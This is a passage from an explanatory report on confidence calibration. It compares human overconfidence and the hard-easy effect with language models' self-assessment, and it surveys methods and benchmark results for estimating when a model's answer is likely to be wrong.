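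To study difficulty, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff graded the questions in advance by how close the two numbers behind each one were. Two cities of similar size make a hard question, and a metropolis paired with a small town makes an easy one. The untrained group's confidence moved in the right direction but not far enough. For every 10 points by which their accuracy differed between easy and hard questions, their confidence differed by only 3.7 points on average. The two would have matched on a test where they got about 78% right. Together, these figures give a rough rule for the group, in percentages:

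confidence ≈ 78 + 0.37 × (accuracy − 78)

On a test where people got 58% right, their confidence would be about 71%, or 13 points too high. On one where they got 90% right, it would be about 82%, or 8 points too low. Because of this pattern, called the hard-easy effect, the same people can look overconfident, underconfident or perfectly calibrated depending on how hard the test is. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe the same pattern across 16 of their own experiments, in which accuracy ranged from 43% to 92% but average confidence only from 65% to 86%.

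### Weather forecasters and physicians

Weather forecasters are the best-known exception. The United States Weather Bureau collected rain forecasts from across the country between April 1967 and March 1968. In one sample of more than 16,800 forecasts for the period immediately ahead, the stated probabilities differed from how often it rained by an average of only 3 percentage points. For forecasts of a later period, the average gap was 5 points.

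These forecasters had given probabilities every day for years, always answering the same question and soon learning from the rain gauge whether they were right. The meteorologist Murphy credited their growing experience with probabilities. An older study fits this explanation. In 1951, eight forecasters in Salt Lake City gave probabilities of rain that were too high across most of the scale. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected hedging, since people complain less about carrying an umbrella for nothing than about getting wet. They also thought more research was needed on how much training and what kind of feedback people need to become well calibrated.

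Physicians usually get slower and less consistent feedback. Some surgeons get report cards on outcomes such as deaths after an operation, but Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, note that nothing similar existed for diagnosis. They also describe a 2013 study in which Meyer and colleagues found that physicians were worse calibrated on difficult cases than on easy ones because their confidence hardly changed with difficulty.

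Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, found a similar pattern in 61 final-year medical students in Brazil. The students diagnosed 12 photographs of skin conditions. On the six easier images they were right 69% of the time and 68% confident. On the six harder ones they were right 20% of the time and still 56% confident. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated because the researchers sorted the images by the students' results, so an image that many students missed by bad luck counted as hard. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had graded their questions in advance to avoid this problem.

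Doctors' confidence carries some information about whether they are right. For *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021) had 117 internal medicine residents in the Netherlands and the United States diagnose eight written cases each. The residents were about 12 points more confident in their correct diagnoses than in their wrong ones. But they said they would have liked to consult another source for 59% of the cases they got right and 68% of those they got wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. If they had handed off every case for which they wanted another source, they would have passed on most of their correct diagnoses and kept about a third of their errors.

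The residents' average confidence was also a poor guide to which of them were more accurate. Differences in average confidence accounted for only 3% of the differences in accuracy. The true link may be stronger, though, because eight cases are too few to measure anyone's accuracy well.

### What feedback repairs

Training can bring people's average confidence closer to their accuracy, either by raising their accuracy or by lowering their confidence. In a 1962 experiment by Oskamp, which Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, undergraduates looked at personality-test profiles and judged whether each hospital patient had come in for psychiatric or medical reasons. Oskamp taught one group some simple rules for the task, and their accuracy rose from 67% to 73% while their confidence stayed at 78%. He gave another group feedback on their calibration, and their confidence fell from 78% to 74% while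 their accuracy stayed at 68%.

It is much harder to teach people to notice which questions are difficult. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave their 500 questions to 15 more people who had completed 3 or 11 training sessions, each with 200 questions followed by feedback on their calibration. These people claimed certainty for only 10% of their answers, and 96% of those were correct. Yet their confidence changed by only 3.0 points for every 10-point change in accuracy, no better than the untrained group's 3.7. Their good overall calibration may have been partly luck, because the test was about as hard as their training questions.

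Eight people who worked on calibration research, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, did better on this measure, at 6.0 points. But they had overcorrected, getting 75% of the answers right while being only 68% confident.

Kuhn and colleagues gave 12 fairly difficult written cases to 69 residents training for general practice in Rotterdam. About half saw the correct diagnosis after each case. On average, the residents diagnosed 42% of the cases correctly and were somewhat overconfident. The feedback didn't reliably improve their calibration. In a later exploratory analysis, residents who received feedback were more underconfident about the cases they had diagnosed correctly, possibly because seeing their mistakes made them warier about all their diagnoses.

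An earlier experiment by Nederhand and colleagues found that the same kind of feedback did improve calibration, but its cases were easy. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that those participants might have learned that they were usually right and then reported high confidence every time, like machine B in the last section. Practice may also matter, since a forecaster answers the same question thousands of times, while the Rotterdam residents saw 12 different conditions once each.

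### Why people are overconfident

One explanation is that people look for evidence that favours their first answer and neglect evidence against it. If so, arguing against themselves should help, and in some psychology experiments it has. Costa Filho and colleagues tested this on their medical students. One group listed the visual features for and against their first diagnosis and two alternatives, while the other did a word puzzle. The first group's final diagnoses were more accurate (50% against 38%), but their confidence was no lower, and the gap between confidence and accuracy didn't shrink reliably. The evidence is limited because the researchers assigned whole teaching groups to each condition, and the students who listed features started slightly ahead.

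A second explanation doesn't assume that people are biased. If confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, it will vary less with difficulty than accuracy does, so it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones, just as the children of very tall parents tend to be shorter than their parents. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff proposed this explanation for the hard-easy effect. It implies that average overconfidence depends partly on how hard the researchers made the test.

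Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, went further and argued that the choice of questions creates much of the effect. Suppose a German has to say which of two cities is larger and doesn't know either population. She uses a cue, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league. Among the larger West German cities in 1988–89, if only one of a pair had a team, that city had the bigger population 91% of the time. According to the theory, people learn such percentages from experience and report them as their confidence, so she would pick the city with the team and say she is 91% sure.

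If the questions are a random sample of such pairs, she will be right about 91% of the time and perfectly calibrated. But quiz writers like surprising questions. If 30 of 100 questions are exceptions to the rule, she will get 70% right and look 21 points overconfident, although she knows as much about German cities as before. The theory also predicts that people will answer differently if asked how many of their last 50 answers were right, because they will then think about how they usually do in quizzes instead of about cities. Two experiments by Gigerenzer and colleagues confirmed these predictions.

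Lichtenstein and colleagues had also worried about deceptive questions, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. Secretaries chose the items for the 500-question test from almanacs and tried to avoid deceptive ones. The untrained group was still 6 points overconfident. The secretaries weren't sampling at random either, so this result doesn't refute Gigerenzer.

His argument also applies to the medical studies. Kuhn's cases included back pain caused by a spinal infection and diarrhoea caused by chronic pancreatitis. A doctor who has learned from ordinary patients will often, and understandably, be wrong about such cases, so the studies probably exaggerate how overconfident doctors usually are. But misplaced confidence does the most harm in unusual cases, so low average overconfidence with ordinary patients would be only partly reassuring.

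### Where the losses arise, and whether the skill is general

People have to infer their own accuracy from cues, which is probably the main reason their confidence is inefficient. Some cues concern the task, such as knowing that a certain type of word is hard to memorize. Others concern the circumstances, such as having learned the word at the end of a list, where recall is better. A third kind comes from the experience of answering, such as how easily the answer came to mind. All of these can mislead. In Staal's experiment, correct diagnoses took 115 seconds on average and wrong ones 129, so speed was only a weak cue to accuracy. Confidence can become even less efficient when people turn a feeling into a rating, because their standards shift, as Rahnev described.

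The evidence on whether self-judgement is one general skill is mixed. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave psychology graduate students 50 questions about psychology and 50 about general knowledge. The students got 76% right on both halves and were equally well calibrated on both, so expertise did not improve calibration once accuracy was the same. Adams and Adams gave eight people calibration feedback over four days on different tasks, including judging coloured dots and lifting weights blindfolded. On the fifth day, they were better calibrated at a word task than eight people who had received no feedback. This suggests that at least some of the skill carries over, although the groups were tiny. According to Steyvers and Peters, later research suggests that perception, memory and reasoning share some processes but also use others specific to each. For both people and machines, good self-judgement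 on one kind of task is therefore only weak evidence of good self-judgement on another.

### People and language models on the same tasks

Few studies have given people and language models the same tasks. The most thorough is *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025), which reports five experiments run between late 2023 and early 2025. The first two were about forecasting. In the first, 502 people predicted the results of American football games over ten weeks, and ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard each made one set of predictions a week. In the second, 106 people predicted nine Oscar winners, and ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each did so 15 times.

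The football result is relevant to Gigerenzer's argument because participants predicted every game, rather than a selection of surprising ones. They got 60.6% right and estimated 58.7%, so they were slightly underconfident. His theory would suggest this, although participants were estimating a total, which the theory treats separately from confidence in single answers. For the Oscars, people predicted an average of 3.7 categories correctly and expected 4.3. Gemini averaged 6.1 for both correct and expected categories.

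The other three experiments tested whether doing a task improves self-judgement. Participants identified quick sketches, answered trivia questions that were hard to look up, or answered questions about life at an unnamed university. After a short practice round with feedback, they estimated how many they would get right. They then did the main round without feedback and estimated how many they had got right. In the table, "error" is the average distance between an estimate and the true score.

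| Task | Participant | Score | Estimate before | Estimate after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sketches | 164 people | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 | 2.95 | 2.36 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 1.47 | 3.67 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 | 9.10 | 13.47 |
| 22 trivia questions | 110 people | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 | 3.51 | 3.72 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 | 3.39 | 3.42 |
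| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 | 4.94 | 6.65 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 2.15 | 1.44 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 | 2.50 | 2.07 |
| 30 university questions | 110 people | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 | 4.84 | 4.28 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 | 6.39 | 6.62 |
| | Gemini Flash 2.0 | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 | 1.57 | 3.58 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 | 1.08 | 1.50 |
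| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 | 3.98 | 3.64 |

Each model did the sketches 30 times and each of the other two tasks 100 times. Gemini's failure on the sketches is the most striking. It identified fewer than one in 20, and afterwards it raised its estimate of its score from 10 to 14.

The table supports a weaker claim than Carnegie Mellon University's press release about the research, *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, in which only the humans appear able to adjust their estimates after a task. Cash gives the example of people who expect 18 right answers, get 15, and then estimate about 16. In the table, people's estimates clearly improved on the sketches and perhaps on the university questions, where the gain could be chance. On the trivia, people became so pessimistic that their average estimate fell below the 11 right answers they could expect from guessing. Claude Haiku's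 estimates improved both times, while Claude Sonnet's improved once and got worse once. ChatGPT's and Gemini's never improved.

Cash and colleagues suggest that people can draw on the experience of struggling with a question and that models can't. This is plausible for ChatGPT and Gemini, but it doesn't explain Haiku's results. It also fits poorly with the finding that Gemma's hidden states carried information about which of its answers were wrong. Some models may have this information but fail to report it.

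Overall, the models were at least as good as people at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The five experiments allow 14 comparisons between a model and the human group, and Cash and colleagues analysed each in two ways. The model had the higher AUROC2 in 10 of the 28 results and the lower in 4, with no clear difference in the other 14. Scores were often low for both. People scored 0.79 on the sketches but only 0.50 on the trivia, which is chance, and the best model on the trivia, Sonnet, scored 0.65. The human participants were paid online volunteers, so matching them is a fairly low standard, and an AI system that reads medical scans should have to match a radiologist instead.

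People and models didn't always misjudge the same items. On the sketches, the words that made people overconfident mostly made ChatGPT overconfident too (a correlation of 0.91). On the trivia, people's overconfidence on each question was almost unrelated to any model's, although most pairs of models were overconfident on similar questions. In a handoff, a person is a better safeguard against a machine's confident errors if the two don't misjudge the same cases.

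### The hard-easy effect in newer models

Nobody seems to have compared the latest models with people in this way. The closest study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), tested 11 somewhat newer models but no people. The models, including GPT-o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all date from 2025 or earlier. Across several sets of questions, their confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%. They were overconfident on law-school logic puzzles, where they scored 59% on average, and mostly underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

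To vary difficulty without changing the type of question, the researchers asked the models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age they had already reached. Each model then gave the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers calculated the real probability from official life tables. For the 1-year margin, the models were 34% confident when the real probability was 10%. For the 20-year margin, they were 81% confident when it was 92%. Their confidence rose by about 5.6 points for every 10-point rise in the real probability, close to the 6.0 for Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experts. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but the models clearly show the hard-easy effect. They presumably have no pride to protect, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on such motives.

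The average combines very different results. For the six ordinary chat models, overconfidence grew by 7.3 points with every 10-point increase in difficulty. For the five models that developers market as reasoning models, it grew by only 1.7. Claude Haiku 3's confidence barely changed. The life-expectancy task may overstate how much better the reasoning models are at judging themselves. The question states the margin of error, so a model can calculate the answer from the approximate distribution of ages at death, without detecting anything about its own thinking. A trivia question has no stated margin of error, so a model has to find some other sign that its answer might be wrong.

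## Ways to obtain a confidence estimate from a machine

Engineers can judge whether a machine is likely to be wrong from the probabilities it computes, its internal activity, what it writes about its own answer, or how much its answers vary between attempts. The methods differ in the resources and access to the machine they need, and each misses some kinds of error. The oldest come from image classification.

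### Output probabilities and temperature scaling

An image classifier produces one score for each class it knows. A function called softmax turns these scores, z, into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. The simplest confidence estimate is the highest of these probabilities. If a network scores a photograph 4 for "mole", 1 for "melanoma" and 0 for "wart", it answers "mole" with 94% confidence. This estimate requires no extra computation, but it is often too high.

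Temperature scaling is the usual repair. It divides every score by the same number, T, so the top class stays on top and accuracy doesn't change. Engineers pick the T that gives the best logarithmic score on labelled images the network didn't train on. A T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. With T = 2, the network still answers "mole", but with 74% confidence. Temperature scaling resembles the relabelling that would turn machine C into machine A in the scoring example.

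Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, so it can't do much for a network that is overconfident about melanomas and underconfident about moles. A temperature chosen on one hospital's photographs may also be wrong for another's. If there are only two classes, temperature scaling leaves the cases in the same order of confidence, so AUROC2 doesn't change. Softmax itself is also limited because its probabilities must add up to 1 over the known classes. The network has to classify a photograph of a shoe as a mole, a melanoma or a wart, and it can give one of them a probability of 94%.

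### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of networks, often about five, that engineers train on the same task from different random starting points. Each image goes through every network, and the average of their probabilities serves as the confidence. Disagreement among the networks is also useful, because it tends to be greater on images unlike those they trained on.

Suppose five networks read two mammograms. On a blurry one, all five give a 60% probability of cancer. On an unusual one, three networks give 99% and two give 1.5%. The average is 60% both times, but entropy tells the two scans apart:

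entropy of the average = average of the networks' entropies + disagreement

The entropy of a 60% probability is 0.97 bits. On the blurry scan, each network's own entropy is also 0.97 bits, so the disagreement is 0. On the unusual scan, each network is nearly certain and their entropies average 0.09 bits, so the disagreement is 0.97 − 0.09 = 0.88 bits. A clinic might retake the blurry scan, because a better picture could resolve the uncertainty, and send the unusual one straight to a radiologist.

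An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation to train and run as a single network. Monte Carlo dropout takes less because it trains only one network, then runs it several times with random parts switched off. Neither method detects an error that all the runs share. If five networks trained on the same scans all classify a cancer as normal tissue, the ensemble will report high confidence and no disagreement.

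### Token probability

Few organisations could afford to train five large language models just to compare them, so developers and users mostly rely on other methods:

| Method | Access needed | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Token probabilities | None |
| Asking whether an answer is true | Token probabilities | One short query |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few tokens |
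| Agreement among repeated answers | Text only | Several more full answers, and comparing them |
| Probe | Hidden states | Almost none, after training on marked answers |
| Separate error predictor | Text only | A run of a second model, after training on marked answers |

The token probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. It resembles softmax confidence, except that the probability of a single fact can be split among many wordings. Suppose a model asked to name the first US president gives a 50% probability to starting with "Washington", 45% to starting with "George", and 5% to everything else. If it answers "Washington", the token probability is 50%, although about 95% of its probability is on the right man. Longer answers also tend to have lower token probabilities. An answer of ten tokens with a probability of 90% each has a token probability of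 only 35%. Averaging the log probabilities, as Cacioli did, corrects for length but still mixes doubt about wording with doubt about fact.

Token probabilities can also be too high. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the claim that chocolate milk comes from brown cows. Each word follows naturally from the ones before it, so the token probabilities may be high even though the claim is false.

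Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided the wording problem by using multiple-choice questions. The model saw all the options and answered with a letter, so each answer could be worded only one way. In this format, their largest model (52 billion parameters) was well calibrated on a wide range of questions, and calibration generally improved with model size. But replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse. The model seems to have been better at comparing concrete options than at judging whether any of them was right.

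These models had no post-training. In versions that Kadavath and colleagues tested after training on human feedback, the probabilities seemed badly miscalibrated, though a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) explains that this kind of training rewards a model for putting its probability on the answers people prefer, rather than for matching how often each answer is right. If the training only sharpens the probabilities, adjusting the temperature can undo it. Kadavath's team expected that heavier training might distort the probabilities in ways that a temperature can't fix.

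### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Another method, which Kadavath and colleagues call P(True), turns an open question into a multiple-choice one. The user gives the model the question and the answer it proposed, asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false, and reads off the probability the model assigns to "(A)". Because the model replies with a letter, the wording of the original answer affects the estimate much less.

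When the prompt contained no worked examples, P(True) was usually close to 50% and badly calibrated. With 20 examples it was reasonably well calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were much more likely to be right than the model's answers in general. This difference in accuracy grew with the size of the model. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped. For example, a model asked whether James Monroe was the third US president would be shown that it had also answered "Thomas Jefferson" twice. This technique helped less with long answers, such as programs and worked solutions to maths problems.

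The weakness of this method is that the model marks its own answers, so a misconception that produced a wrong answer can also make it look true. In the study, every model judged answers from smaller models more easily than those from larger ones, presumably because weaker models make cruder mistakes. A model may therefore have trouble checking its own best work.

### Stated confidence

The simplest method that works with any chatbot is to ask it for an answer and the probability that the answer is right. The probability applies to the answer's meaning, so the wording of the answer shouldn't affect it. The user needs access only to text.

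Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with another estimate, for which they sampled ten answers to each question and took the share that matched the most common one in meaning. They used general trivia (TriviaQA), science exam questions (SciQ) and questions that invite popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA). They also tried asking for four guesses with a probability for each, and kept the most probable guess. The table gives the calibration errors for two models:

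| Model | Questions | Ten sampled answers | Stated confidence | Stated, with four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Trivia | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.054 |
| | Science | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| | Misconceptions | 0.451 | 0.389 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | Trivia | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| | Science | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| | Misconceptions | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

Asking the model for alternative answers helped in five of the six rows, as it sometimes does with people. Having the model write out its reasoning before answering didn't improve calibration. Confidence given as a number did at least as well as confidence given in phrases such as "almost certain", which the researchers converted to probabilities using a survey of 123 people.

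Stated confidence was better mostly in calibration. To test how well each method ranked the answers, the team measured accuracy as more of the least certain answers were dropped. On trivia, the two methods ranked answers about equally well for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but sampling was clearly better for Claude 1 and Llama 2. Since engineers can fix calibration afterwards with temperature scaling, the case for using stated confidence in a handoff was weaker than it appears from the table.

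Xiong and colleagues were less optimistic. On a set of school maths problems, four models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, but were right much less often. In one comparison, methods that used only text had an AUROC2 of 0.522, and methods that used token probabilities had 0.605. They call this gap narrow, but chance is 0.5, so the text-only methods could barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

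All of these models are long out of date. Newer models still tend to report confidence levels clustered at the top of the scale, and a 2026 experiment suggests that the scale itself partly causes this.

### How the rating scale changes the report

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on about 3,100 questions covering general knowledge, school maths and popular misconceptions. On the usual confidence scale from 0 to 100, each model used between 15 and 28 different numbers, and its three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 for 68% of its answers, but only 79% of those were right. GPT-5.2 most often reported 95, and was right 85% of the time when it did. Gemini's reports are of limited use for a handoff rule, because no cut-off can separate the right answers from the wrong ones among those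 it reported at 100.

The researchers then changed only the scale, and added an older model, Llama 3 8B, as a check. These are the averages for the seven models:

| Scale | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| meta-d′ | 1.34 | 1.45 | 1.59 | 1.49 | 1.51 |
| M-ratio | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

The 0–20 scale gave the best result for every model, and accuracy on the questions hardly changed. Its advantage over the 0–100 scale also held for the two models retested with more random sampling, and for GPT-5.2 with different prompts.

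The M-ratios need some caution because Dai and Wang calculated them with the method that Cacioli had to abandon. Their meta-d′ is easier to interpret because it measures how well a confidence cut-off separates right answers from wrong ones. It was higher on 0–20 than on 0–100 for all seven models, but only by 0.03 to 0.12. The cut-offs were fixed at 90% and 95% of the scale, so the result depends partly on whether the numbers a model uses most fall above or below them. On a scale from 0 to 5, only a 5 counts as high confidence, which may be why that scale did so badly. A comparison over all possible cut-offs would be more convincing. Switching to 0–20 is easy, though, and seems worth trying in the meantime.

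Other changes to the scale had worse effects. When the lowest allowed value was 60 instead of 0, the models' reports stayed near the top instead of spreading over the new range, and GPT-5.2's meta-d′ fell from 1.84 to 1.38. On a scale from 0 to 73, between 71% and 83% of reports were still multiples of five. On a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's reports were well outside the range. People have trouble with rating scales too, but few would answer that far outside the range. The models' behavior is what one would expect if they partly produce numbers that are common in text about confidence, rather than converting an internal estimate to the user's scale.

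### Agreement among repeated answers

Instead of asking for a number, a user can ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. The software has to pick tokens with some randomness, or every answer would be the same. The confidence in an answer is the share of the M samples that match it:

confidence = (number of matching answers) / M

Xiong and colleagues relate this to ensembles, with repeated runs of one model in place of several networks. They also varied the question by paraphrasing it or adding a misleading hint, on the theory that a model is less likely to change an answer it has good grounds for.

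Software that compares answers letter by letter would count "Vermeer" and "Johannes Vermeer" as a disagreement. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping the answers by meaning first. Another language model usually does the grouping, and puts two answers together if each implies the other. Suppose a model answers the question of who painted *Girl with a Pearl Earring* ten times:

| Meaning | Wordings | Share |
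|---|---|---|
| Vermeer | "Vermeer" (3), "Johannes Vermeer" (2), "Jan Vermeer" (1) | 0.6 |
| Rembrandt | "Rembrandt" (2), "Rembrandt van Rijn" (1) | 0.3 |
| Frans Hals | "Frans Hals" (1) | 0.1 |

If s_k is the share of answers with meaning k, then

semantic entropy = −Σ s_k log₂ s_k = 0.44 + 0.52 + 0.33 ≈ 1.30 bits

The entropy would be 0 bits if all ten answers meant the same thing and 3.32 bits if they all differed in meaning. If each of the six wordings counted as a separate answer, it would be 2.45 bits. Grouping by meaning removes the extra 1.15 bits, which come from different ways of writing the painter's name. When token probabilities are available, the shares can be calculated from them instead of by counting answers.

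Semantic entropy also depends on how the other answers are spread. If the four that didn't say Vermeer had all said Rembrandt, the entropy would be 0.97 bits, and if they had named four different painters, it would be 1.77. The simple share is 60% in all three cases. But entropy isn't a probability of being right, so engineers have to use marked examples to work out how likely an answer is to be right at 1.30 bits.

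One formula in Xiong and colleagues combines agreement with stated confidence by dividing the total stated confidence of the matching answers by the total for all answers. If the model had stated 90% for each "Vermeer" and 60% for each of the others, the result would be 5.4 / (5.4 + 2.4) = 69%, compared with 60% from agreement alone. Repeated sampling made it easier to pick out wrong answers in their tests, but no single method was best throughout, and all of them did poorly on questions that need professional knowledge, such as law.

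The most obvious drawback is that generating ten answers takes ten times as much computation as generating one, and grouping them can take up to 45 comparisons. That may be acceptable for a trivia question but not for a task that takes an AI agent several hours. Agreement is also misleading when a question has many right answers. A model asked to name a French city could give ten different answers, all correct.

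The more dangerous failure is a consistent mistake. A model that has picked up a popular misconception may repeat it ten times out of ten. In experiments by Tian and colleagues, GPT-4's calibration error based on sampled answers was 0.078 on trivia but 0.445 on questions about misconceptions. Low semantic entropy shows that the model's answer is stable, which is only indirect evidence that the answer is true.

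### Probes on hidden states

To build a probe, researchers put thousands of questions to the model, mark the answers, and save the hidden states at a fixed point, such as the last token of each answer. They then train the probe on these to predict which answers were right. In the simplest case it computes

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is the list of numbers in the hidden state, w contains a weight for each number, and b is a constant. Training determines w and b. Computing a confidence estimate then takes a single multiplication and almost no time. The Gemma experiment showed that a probe can pick up more than the model's stated confidence reveals. Only the developer, or someone running a model with published weights, can use this method.

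Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict, before answering a question, how likely it was to be right. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained an extra output to predict the share that were correct. They call this prediction P(IK), for "I know". The method resembles a probe, except that they retrained the whole model along with the new output. The prediction rose when the prompt included a relevant document, so it reflected the information available to the model and not just the topic.

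The main risk with any trained predictor is that it works only on questions like those it learned from. The researchers tested this by training one predictor on trivia alone and another on trivia, arithmetic, Python programming and a task that requires guessing the last word of a passage. The figures show how well each separated questions the model could mostly answer from those it couldn't, on the same scale as AUROC2:

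| Test questions | Trained on trivia | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python programming | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School maths problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Neither predictor had trained on school maths, so the last row is the fairest test of whether broader training helps with unfamiliar tasks. It did help, but the broadly trained predictor still did much worse than on the tasks it had trained on. Calibration transferred worse than ranking. The predictor trained on trivia gave low estimates for nearly all the last-word questions, so a handoff rule with a cut-off chosen on trivia would have passed almost all of them to a person.

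### A separate model that predicts errors

Engineers can also train a second model to estimate, from a question and the first model's answer, the probability that the answer is right. It learns from examples marked right or wrong. This works with any machine, including a vendor's model whose internals the engineers can't inspect, and they can recalibrate the second model without changing the first. But they need marked answers to train it, and a new batch whenever the vendor updates its model, because the new version will make different mistakes.

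A separate predictor can't have privileged access to what the first model knows. If two questions look equally hard but the first model has learned the answer to only one, nothing in the text may reveal which. This matters less when a model's success depends mostly on the general difficulty of the questions. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability that had learned from different text, and found that each predicted its own success only somewhat better than the other's. An outside predictor may therefore be nearly as accurate for handoff, although these models were small by today's standards.

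### How current models do

Most of the recent published figures come from a different kind of test, in which a model can decline to answer. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs one of the largest, with factual questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining leaves the score unchanged. Scores range from −100 to 100. When the test came out in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), so they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones.

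In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, so it must get about 12% wrong, which leaves about 9% that it declines or answers only in part. The older Claude models took the first version of the test, and Artificial Analysis (2026) gives figures from which their results can be worked out in the same way:

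| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.0 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 |

Fable 5.1 answered more questions than Fable 5 and got more right but also more wrong, so its net score stayed the same. Fable 5.2 did improve, probably by more than the table shows, because version 1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 44 on the first version in results from Artificial Analysis, one point more than Fable 5.1.

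The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model didn't get right. For Fable 5.2 this works out at a little over half. Artificial Analysis reports only 4% for two versions of Google's Gemini 4, so they give wrong answers to less than 5% of all questions. But their net scores are no higher than 64, so they can't be getting more than about two-thirds of the questions right. If a person took over every question that the model didn't answer, Gemini 4 would hand over at least three times as many as Fable 5.2 and let through far fewer errors. Which is better depends on how much harm an error does. The hallucination rate isn't enough to judge a model by, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. A small model with about 1.7 billion parameters comes third on this measure, at 8%.

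These figures record whether a model answered or declined, not how confident it was, so they don't come from any of the methods above. If a model's probability of being right is p, answering earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, which favors answering whenever p is above 50%. A clinic that wants to hand over every case below 90% confidence would learn little from a test that rewards answering at 51%. The test also doesn't measure how many declined questions the model would have got right.

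Developers may use "calibrated" more loosely in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's card as calling Claude Mythos 5.2 "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". The phrase means that when participants in an exercise used the model on difficult scientific problems, it overestimated how original small changes to existing work were. The criticism also applies to Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). This is a useful warning for researchers, but it doesn't measure how often the model is right when it reports 90% confidence.

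The closest figures for stated confidence are for the previous generation of models. With confidence stated on the usual scale from 0 to 100, Dai and Wang found a calibration error of 0.08 and an AUROC2 of 0.88 for GPT-5.2, and 0.15 and 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.2's reports were useful for separating its right answers from its wrong ones, and Gemini's were less so. Gemini 4's low hallucination rate doesn't show that its stated confidence is any better, since a model can learn to decline questions without learning to state accurate confidence in the answers it gives.

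## What a model's stated confidence is based on

When a chatbot reports that it is 90% sure, the number might come from an evaluation it made while answering. Or the model might make the number up when asked, as a person can for an answer they never thought about. Models often report the same few round numbers, which fits the second explanation. But researchers have changed models' hidden states and found good evidence that the number comes from an evaluation made while answering, at least in some open models.

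Even when a model's stated confidence comes from a real evaluation, that evaluation may not be specific to the model. A model may report low confidence because it lacks a particular fact, or only because it recognises a kind of question that most models get wrong. The difference doesn't matter for many uses, but it does when someone has to choose between two models.

### How Gemma 3 27B arrives at its number

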